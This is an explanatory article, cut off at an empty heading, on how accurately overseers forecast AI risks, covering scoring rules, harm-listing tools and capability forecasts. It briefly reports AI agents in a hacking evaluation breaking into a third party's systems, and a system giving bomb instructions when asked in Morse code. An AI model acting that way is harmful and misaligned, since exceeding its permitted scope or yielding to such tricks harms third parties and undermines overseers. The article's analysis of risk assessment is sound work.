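# How accurately people forecast the risks of AI systems they oversee or approve

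## What a risk forecast about an AI system consists of and how it is scored

People who build, approve and supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to judge in advance what could go wrong with them. For example, a company about to release a chatbot has to judge whether criminals will get useful help from it, and a hospital that buys software for reading brain scans has to estimate how many bleeds the software will miss. Such a judgement becomes a *risk forecast* when someone states it as a probability, a rate or a date, either for a harm or for a step that leads to one. An example is "There is a 2% chance that this system contributes to a billion-dollar cyberattack within a year." A statement such as "The remaining risk is acceptable" doesn't count as a risk forecast, because no later event could show it to be wrong.

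People base decisions on these judgements even when no one writes down a number. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes the aim of risk assessment as understanding how severe and how likely a harm is. It adds that consequential choices about developing and releasing AI depend on the answer.

### The people who make the forecasts

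Here an *overseer* is anyone responsible for approving, auditing or supervising an AI system, inside or outside the company that built it. An *approver* is an overseer who decides whether a system may be released, sold or used.

Inside a company, the overseers may sit on a release committee. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards on a new model are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections. Under the policy itself, the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's executives are the approvers because they can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

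An outside evaluator tests a system it does not own. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, examined OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two versions of a virology test.

One such regulator is the European Union's AI Office. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must send the Office their safety frameworks, which are written policies on how they find and limit catastrophic risks. A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

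Another group consists of the organisations that deploy a system and the people who supervise it day to day. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool that flags bleeding in head scans. A governance committee in the radiology department restricts the tool to certain groups of patients. The radiologist at the screen checks each result and overrides the ones that look wrong, while a clinical safety officer watches for slow decline in the tool's performance across many cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robotics company that must decide whether an AI agent may write code for robots working beside people. The paper includes draft tests of whether the person deciding understands the case.

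The scope of these people's forecasts ranges from one scan and a few minutes for the radiologist to whole companies over years for the AI Office.

### The links of a risk forecast

Nobody can look up the yearly chance that a new AI model helps to cause a disaster. Risk analysts in nuclear power and aviation have long faced the same problem, and they handle it by breaking the path to a disaster into steps and estimating each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI. It defines risk as the frequency of the events that start a chain of steps, times the probability that the whole chain completes, times the size of the resulting harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a simplified version for a single scenario, which multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that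 somebody misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm.

For an overseer it helps to separate five links, since each calls for a different sort of knowledge. For any one kind of harm:

**forecast of harms per year = H × C × N × F × (1 − S)**

- H is 1 if the overseer has thought of this harm and 0 if not. It's an odd factor but an honest one, because a harm that nobody listed gets a forecast of zero by default.
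- C is the probability that the system has the *capability* the harm requires, meaning that it can do the thing at all when somebody tests it properly.
- N is what people do with it: the number of occasions per year on which someone uses the system in a way that could lead to the harm.
- F is how often the system fails on such an occasion. It may give a wrong answer, act outside its instructions, or comply with a request it should refuse.
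- S is the share of those failures that safeguards stop before anyone gets hurt. Safeguards include automatic filters, monitoring, and the human supervisor.

In an invented example, an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack (C = 0.5), and expects 200 attempts a year. The overseer also expects the model to comply with one attempt in ten and the filters to catch 95% of those. The forecast is 0.5 × 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 successful attacks a year. A colleague who accepts the other figures but expects the filters to catch 99% would forecast 0.1, so a difference of four percentage points in one estimate cuts the forecast to a fifth. If each of the four numbers multiplied is half what it should be, the forecast is too low by a factor of sixteen.

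The same formula applies to the hospital, with C equal to 1 because nobody doubts that the tool can miss a bleed. If the tool checks 1,000 patients with bleeds in a year and misses 5% of them, and the radiologist catches 90% of those misses, five patients a year go home with an undetected bleed.

The factors depend on one another, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* warns, so each estimate has to take the earlier links as given. A model that is good at hacking will attract more attempts, and the people best able to use it are probably also the best at getting past filters. Multiplying four estimates that specialists made separately can therefore give a badly wrong result. The product is also an average. In the cyber example, a forecast of half an attack per year means one a year if the capability exists and none if it doesn't, and an overseer may well want to plan for the first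 case. A count of harms also doesn't measure how bad each would be, which is why Murray and colleagues multiply by size at the end.

AI can raise a risk in several ways at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of *uplift*, the improvement that access to an AI system gives people over their other means: attacks succeed more often, attackers launch more of them, or attackers target richer and better-defended victims. To estimate any of these, the modellers first need a baseline for the risk with little or no AI.

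Evidence usually covers only one link. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses tests of dangerous capabilities to find out whether safeguards are necessary, and simulated attacks, or red teaming, to find out whether they are sufficient. SecureBio's work on Astra shows how much can remain uncertain between links. In a test of evading biosecurity screening, one of the model's responses was the first SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both criteria, but the expert reviewers had doubts about its efficiency and reliability and couldn't say whether it would work in practice. Murray and colleagues make a similar but broader complaint that company policies set thresholds for what a model can do, although capability is only the source of the risk.

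### Calibration and two scores

*Calibration* is the agreement between the probabilities an overseer gives to yes-or-no events and how often those events happen. If a well-calibrated overseer gives many events a 10% probability, about one in ten of them happens. In symbols, P(event | forecast = q) = q for every value q that the overseer uses.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without distinguishing dangerous systems from others. Suppose 3% of comparable past systems had a serious *incident*, a recorded case in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. That 3% is the *base rate*. An overseer who answers "3%" for every new system will be well calibrated as long as the rate holds, but will give the dangerous systems the same forecast as the rest.

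Scoring rules reward both things, calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. Write q for the forecast, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then:

**Brier score = average of (q − o)²**

**Logarithmic score = average of −[o × ln q + (1 − o) × ln(1 − q)]**

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, though some authors flip the sign of the logarithmic score. A forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The same forecast gets a logarithmic score of 0.105 if the event doesn't happen and 2.303 if it does.

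Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. Propriety doesn't make the forecaster's beliefs correct, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out. It also leaves open how to rank two forecasters who are both wrong, and that ranking matters a great deal for rare harms.

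Consider an event with a true yearly probability of 0.5%. One overseer says 1%, twice the truth. Another says 0.1%, a fifth of the truth. With probability 0.005 the event happens and with probability 0.995 it doesn't, so the expected Brier scores are:

- for 1%: 0.005 × 0.99² + 0.995 × 0.01² = 0.0049005 + 0.0000995 = 0.005000
- for 0.1%: 0.005 × 0.999² + 0.995 × 0.001² = 0.004990 + 0.000001 = 0.004991

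The lower forecast wins, by nine millionths. The expected logarithmic scores are:

- for 1%: 0.005 × 4.605 + 0.995 × 0.01005 = 0.02303 + 0.01000 = 0.03303
- for 0.1%: 0.005 × 6.908 + 0.995 × 0.00100 = 0.03454 + 0.00100 = 0.03553

This time the higher forecast wins. Adding the true value and a flat zero gives:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.005000 | infinite |
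| 0.1% | 0.004991 | 0.03553 |
| 0.5% (the truth) | 0.004975 | 0.03148 |
| 1% | 0.005000 | 0.03303 |

The Brier score depends on the difference between the forecast and the true risk, which here is 0.5%. A forecast of 0.1% misses by 0.4 percentage points and a forecast of 1% misses by 0.5, so 0.1% is expected to score better. The logarithmic score depends on the ratio, so it treats 0.1%, which is five times too low, as a much bigger error than 1%, which is twice too high. Alarmingly, an overseer who calls the harm impossible (top row) can expect exactly the same Brier score as one who says 1%.

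In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) found the same behaviour in weather forecasting. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of one in four, even though a forecast of zero means the event is impossible. Jewson wanted meteorologists to drop the Brier score altogether, which seems too strong. The logarithmic score has a drawback too, because a single event after a forecast of zero makes the whole record infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts were. The two scores also disagree in the example above only if the true probability is between about 0.39% and 0.55%. Above that range the forecast of 1% does better on both scores, and below it the forecast of 0.1% does.

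The choice of score should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers an alarm that goes off when a probability crosses a threshold, and suggests the logarithmic score where overconfidence could lead to deaths. Release decisions can also depend on a threshold. Under a rule that a system may be released only if its yearly risk is below 0.2%, the overseer with the better Brier score would approve the system and the other would block it. If the true risk is 0.5%, blocking it is right. A good Brier score averaged over rare harms is therefore weak evidence that an overseer can be trusted with decisions about them.

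Forecasts of how large a harm will be, in deaths or dollars, are even harder to score. According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), proper scores cannot reliably distinguish forecasts that differ only on the most extreme outcomes. Scoring only the occasions when disaster struck rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes weighted scores that emphasize extreme outcomes and remain proper.

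### Why the outcomes are missing

All of this assumes that there are outcomes to score. For overseers there mostly aren't.

Severe harms are rare. If the chance of one is 0.5% a year, there is a 95% chance of ten years without an event and about a 60% chance of a century without one. In every year without an event, the overseer who said 0.1% gets the better score under both rules. A single event would reverse the logarithmic ranking, but it would take about 17,000 independent yearly forecasts, more than anyone has, for the expected gap between the two overseers' scores to stand out clearly from chance (twice its standard error). Murray and colleagues say there is too little data on realised harm from AI to test their risk models properly. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the absence of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the rate. Some severe harms would also be irreversible,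 as Stelling and colleagues note, which would leave no chance to learn from the first one.

When people act on a warning, it also becomes harder to tell whether the warning was accurate. In 2026, AI agents that were running a hacking evaluation for OpenAI broke into a third party's systems, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its training for two weeks, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and added safeguards. If Astra then goes a year without a serious accident, that record would fit both a danger that was small all along and precautions that worked. OpenAI also states, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards it already had on its public products would have prevented the incident. That may be true, but no one can rerun the events of that summer to check.

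A forecast about a blocked system can't be scored, because the system is never used. A regulator who blocks ten products, each judged to have a 20% chance of causing serious harm, never finds out whether two, none or seven of them would have caused it. Only approved systems produce outcomes, and they were approved because they looked safe. Those outcomes sometimes show that a forecast was too optimistic, but hardly ever that one was too cautious.

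The last obstacle is that few approvers write down a probability. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that none expressed the company's risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what chance of such harm the company would accept. Others relied on unquantified phrases such as "meaningful uplift". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that such frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Murray and colleagues give the example of the US aviation regulator, which requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

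When OpenAI announced that Astra was fit for release, it said the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That statement gives no probability, so one can't compute a Brier score from it. The system card contains many numbers, but they mostly concern the capability and failure links. For example, OpenAI set an indicative danger threshold of 0.75 for one new biology test, and Astra scored no higher than 0.45.

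Single links do at least produce outcomes that can be checked, such as whether a later model reaches a given test score. Failures that testers missed also appear in use. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. Developers can also estimate rates of misbehaviour ahead of time, for example by simulating deployment, and check them later. OpenAI ran such a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The system card sensibly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

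### Who stands in for the overseers

Researchers who want to score forecasts therefore study people who will state probabilities on questions whose answers will become known. Some are *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Others are *domain experts*, specialists in a subject such as virology or machine learning. Studies also include AI developers, and ordinary users who predict whether a tool's next answer will be right. Researchers often combine several people's answers into one *aggregate forecast*, such as by taking the median.

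Some groups of forecasters resemble real overseers more closely than others. Developers know the most about the systems, and they work for the same employers as a release committee and presumably share some of its incentives. Domain experts already inform decisions, as when OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts before setting the 0.75 threshold. But so few people understand both AI and a particular danger that Murray and colleagues are exploring whether language models could make the estimates instead. Superforecasters have the best-documented records but usually no inside access, and a bad forecast loses them points in a tournament, while an approver's can derail a product launch or lead to someone's death. Volunteers who spend half an hour checking a simulated diagnostic tool do roughly the same task as a radiologist, but without the training, patients or liability.

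## Listing the harms a system may cause

An overseer needs to list the possible harms before estimating their probabilities, because leaving a harm off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Researchers check such lists mainly against incident databases, which are public collections of AI incidents that volunteers and journalists compile, largely from news reports.

### What developers and researchers listed

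The largest comparison starts from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected about 460,000 of these cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models.

Only 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on risks or limitations, down from 17% in a 2022 snapshot, and in about 53,000 of those the developer had left the site's template unfilled. Exact duplicates made up 96% of the risk sections, which left 2,672 cards with unique risk text. Rao and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract the individual risks from these cards, then merged those that overlapped into a catalog of 2,863 distinct risks. Some are precise, such as a model's trouble with texts above a certain length, but others, such as "makes mistakes", would apply to any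 model.

Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' risks with 967 risks that researchers had named in published frameworks, and with 869 recorded incidents. The shares by category were:

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
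| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about the model itself. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks they mentioned and 27% of incidents, while system failures and limitations made up 37% of the risks and 24% of incidents. Malicious use made up a larger share of incidents than of the risks developers mentioned. It accounted for more than a fifth of incidents, including the 15% that involved fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. The developer of one text-to-video model had listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", but not what people might do with those faces.

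Rao and colleagues suggest that experts overlook these harms because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour. This seems plausible, since running a model can show a developer that it misreads long texts but not who plans to use it for fraud.

The researchers gave much more space to slow harms, such as rising inequality and the concentration of power, than the incident records did. Rao and colleagues call this forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and seldom make the news. They may be right, but the same delay and lack of coverage mean that incident data can't confirm it.

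### How much of the comparison survives

The percentages measure emphasis rather than foresight. An overseer needs to list a harm only once. The researchers' 17% for malicious use represents about 160 entries, so as a group they can hardly have missed it. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a developer who writes ten more sentences about bias also lowers the share for fraud without having forgotten about it.

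Another problem with the developers' column is that it includes copied text. Rao and colleagues used all 37,401 mentions of risks rather than the 2,863 distinct ones, reasoning that the same risk can also recur in the other two sources. If thousands of people adapt a popular model and copy its paragraph on bias, that paragraph is counted thousands of times.

The incident column depends on what journalists cover. They are more likely to report a fake video of a US congressman than a speech recogniser that works slightly worse for some dialects. The database also covers very different systems from those on Hugging Face, where 62% of the models are language models. In one of its incidents, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and it would be unfair to blame the developer of a translation model for not listing that harm.

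People had already categorised the researchers' risks by hand, but GPT-4o categorised the incidents and the risks in developers' model cards. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time, and its most common error was to label a risk as malicious use when people had put it in another category. If it made the same error with the incidents, that could explain part of the five-point gap in malicious use between the researchers' risks (17%) and the incidents (22%). It can't explain the developers' 4%, because the same error would have raised that figure.

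The study's biggest weakness as evidence about overseers' accuracy is that many of the cards probably come from individuals and small teams who adapted somebody else's model and approve only their own uploads. A release committee at a large company works from internal risk assessments, which the study doesn't cover.

Two conclusions are well supported. The first is that public documentation of risk is mostly blank or copied. This comes from counting and doesn't depend on the news or on GPT-4o's sorting. The second is that when developers do write publicly about risk, they describe what the model gets wrong and rarely what people might do with it. The known errors are too small to explain the gap of 4% against 22%. The claim that researchers also overlook fraud is much weaker, and the data don't show what approvers miss.

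### What companies had listed before the harm occurred

A fairer test of foresight would check which harms each company had listed before something went wrong. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Risks Count?*, using the reports that companies file with the US securities regulator. These reports must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company can be liable for misleading statements in them. Using a list of 24 types of harm, the team checked whether the company involved in each of 1,901 incidents from the past decade had already disclosed the type of harm that occurred.

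In 45% of cases, the company's filings had already warned of that type of harm. The share was 62% for system failures, but only 1% for what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and the centralisation of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a type of harm that Alphabet's filings had not mentioned. Chance doesn't explain the low share for social system harms. When the team randomly shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents from the same year, 29% of the social system harms matched an earlier warning.

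Fraud seems to stand out less as an overlooked harm in this study than in the model cards. Going by the study's figures, about 56% of fraud incidents had no earlier warning of that type, compared with 55% of all incidents and 38% of system failures.

Companies' lists have improved greatly. The share of incidents whose type a company disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed whole groups, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. But companies began to list more types of harm at around the same time as one another, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when anyone could read about chatbots going wrong. Adding a harm already in the newspapers takes less foresight than anticipating a new one. And when a company had an incident of a type it hadn't listed, it disclosed that type afterwards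 only 9% of the time.

These filings come from companies that approve AI systems, so they reflect real overseers more closely than most model cards do, but they are legal documents written for investors. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of harm before just 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Someone at Amazon had very likely imagined a warehouse robot injuring a worker, but the company probably judged that such an injury wouldn't matter to its share price. If so, the 45% understates foresight. On the other hand, the matching was generous, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

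### Tools for making longer lists

Several research teams have built software to help people think of harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts from a short description of a planned system, such as one that screens job applicants. The user then sees a grid with the affected people in the rows and the ways the system could go wrong in the columns. The layout comes from the ethical matrix, a tool for thinking through the effects of biotechnology in food production. Each cell holds a short scene, such as one in which the software has wrongly judged you unqualified for a job. Paid online workers and the language model GPT-3 complete a sentence about why you may be harmed.

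Across five uses of AI, this produced 4,113 answers, and the researchers judged 93% of them meaningful. In the hiring example, the workers and GPT-3 each came up with about 11 kinds of harm per affected group, and 13.6 together. But combining them also doubled the number of answers, so some of that gain would have come from collecting twice as many answers from any source. Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine professionals in responsible AI, including people in charge of company policy and compliance, who are about as close to real overseers as anyone in these studies. They said the tool listed harms they wouldn't have thought of, but that it also replaced imagining harms with reviewing a very long list.

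*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built into the software in which developers write instructions for a language model. A warning symbol appears beside the instructions. Clicking it opens a panel with some possible uses and harms, along with news about related incidents. From there the user can open and edit a branching diagram that runs from uses to affected people to harms.

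The study of Farsight is the only one here that randomly assigned people to different tools and then measured what they could do unaided. The participants were 42 people at Google, including software engineers and product managers. Each spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser, then practised on another product with Farsight, a simplified version of it, or a written guide based on existing checklists. They then listed the harms of an article summariser without help. Those who had practised with Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than at the start, and those who had practised with the simplified version listed 3.0 more. The number hardly changed for those who had used the written guide.

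It is unclear whether the longer lists were better. Seven raters, four of whom wrote the paper, scored each harm for likelihood and severity, and the average scores didn't change significantly. But the raters barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One participant had suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of that harm as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4.

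People did change how they searched for harms. Before using a tool, most participants began with how the feature could fail, much like the developers on Hugging Face. Afterwards, more of them began with who might use it and for what, and Wang and colleagues report that Farsight did more than the written guide to make people consider misuse. For a maths tutor, Farsight sometimes suggested that scammers would use it to explain investment schemes to their victims, which some participants found relevant and others unrealistic. Such suggestions are a nuisance to review, but they address misuse, the category that developers leave out most.

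*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) is a newer system that finds past incidents relevant to a product. The user describes the product and gets the five most relevant incidents from a collection of about 2,000. Each comes with the features it shares with the product, a scenario of how something similar could happen again, ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggested precautions. In 86% of comparisons, GPT-4o preferred these incidents to those found by a simple text search. However, the system had learned its ranking from GPT-4o's own ratings, which may have biased the comparison in its favour. One of the researchers compared 50 of the pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

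Tang and colleagues repeated the test on 150 products that appeared after the training data ended, and the result was nearly the same (85%). This did not test foresight, because GPT-4o was again judging relevance and nobody checked whether any of those products later caused a similar incident. In a separate study, 21 graduate students and researchers sketched a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 questions. The study had no comparison group, and people who spend longer on a plan may like it better whatever tool they use.

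Some methods for listing harms leave out certain kinds. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used 774 past cases of AI use to make seven charts that compare how well a system would need to perform with how well it realistically can. For instance, a few errors in a voicemail transcript do little damage, but a court transcript has to be nearly perfect. The team deliberately left out cases of misuse such as identity theft, so an overseer who relied on these charts alone would overlook the same harms as the developers on Hugging Face. The team has tried the charts on only six case studies.

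AI may also help less when the subject is specialised. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people worked in teams, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions improved the teams' assessments of a chatbot companion, on measures such as how plausible and how unusual the listed effects were. They made little difference for software that helps allocate donor kidneys, where a missed harm could lead to a patient's death.

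These studies counted harms, measured their variety, or asked people (and in one case GPT-4o) for their opinion. None compared people's lists with harms that later occurred. To do that, researchers could give some overseers a tool shortly before a launch and others none, then compare both groups' lists with the incidents of the next few years. Using old products would be quicker but wouldn't work, because a language model can easily "predict" an incident if it has already processed reports of it.

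## Predicting what the next AI systems will be able to do

Once a harm is on the list, the overseer has to judge whether a system is capable of causing it. Tests can largely answer that for an existing system, but for the next one the overseer has to forecast whether it will have the capability, and when. Timing matters because many company policies require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, and safeguards take time to build. If a model crosses the threshold sooner than the company expected, the company has to hold it back or release it with too little protection. Regulators need even more warning, because the rules they write this year will apply to models that nobody has trained yet.

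Forecasts of capability are fairly easy to check. If someone predicts that the best AI system will score 60% on a *benchmark* (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) by the end of December, anyone can look up the result in January.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts and asked them 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that then occurred:

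| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

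Experts and superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. For the olympiad, the gap looks small on the Brier score (0.84 for experts, 0.95 for superforecasters) but larger on the logarithmic score (2.5 and 3.8).

These four misses are closer to one mistake than to four, because all of them depended on how fast language models would improve. But other forecasters made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a series of forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated scores on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

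The experts' more accurate AI forecasts may reflect greater optimism about technology in general rather than better knowledge of AI. Domain experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters on the tournament's climate questions, but there the optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

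Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that the rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule is therefore a poor guide for someone overseeing AI systems, since it would have predicted that benchmark scores would stay at their 2022 levels.

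Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The evidence that the median beat the no-change rule was weak, and there was none that it beat the trend. A median removes individual quirks but not an error that most of the group shares, such as expecting language models to improve slowly.

The organisers also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. One reason may be that the two camps gave similar answers to the short-run questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near one. Four months of discussion also hardly changed anyone's mind. An approver whose advisers put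 the long-run risk at 1% and 10% therefore can't yet use their forecasting records to decide between them.

### A better year for benchmark forecasts

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Around the end of 2024, 421 people responded to an invitation from the publication AI Digest to predict where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The respondents resembled junior staff on an AI safety team more than members of a release committee. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction.

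| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

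About a third of the respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across all five benchmarks combined, 81% of those ranges contained it, which is excellent calibration, although five results is a small sample.

Forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, the benchmark closest to a serious harm, where respondents guessed too low. Epoch AI suspects two causes, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some said the tasks were hard but didn't consider how fast scores were already rising. Others reasoned that companies would avoid reporting a high hacking score because it would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Respondents guessed too high on SWE-Bench Verified, arguing that companies were training their models for that test and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound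 and is puzzled that the score didn't end up nearer 90%.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other in the overall median. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

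The results are also less certain than they look in the table. The 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own testing, but Epoch AI's testing, which supplied the final figure, gave the same model at most 18.7%. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, so forecasters were partly predicting scores on a test that didn't exist yet. An overseer who writes a benchmark score into an approval rule would face the same problems, and should probably also specify who runs the test and which version they use.

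### Predicting when a company will raise its own risk rating

The survey also asked about risk ratings that approvers themselves rely on. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. Respondents also gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so that forecast could not be checked.

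On the three questions that can be scored, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three outcomes are far too few to say that the respondents had no skill at these questions, but the same people's benchmark forecasts in the same survey were clearly better.

On the weapons question, a model could meet OpenAI's definition of "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in the field. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model only had to meet the easier of the two conditions, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second. Forecasters had underestimated how much a model could help a beginner, as superforecasters and biology experts also did in a separate study.

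A risk rating is partly a decision by the company. Someone who forecasts it has to predict the model, the tests, how the company will interpret the results, and whether the category will still exist at the end of the year. Some respondents thought that OpenAI would be reluctant to raise its ratings. The company's role in the decision makes ratings harder for outsiders to predict than scores. Members of its own safety group would know much more about how it decides, but no published survey has tested them.

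Respondents also underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue is a rough sign of how much people use these systems, and so of how many opportunities for harm there are, but it doesn't directly measure capability.

### Forecasts for 2026

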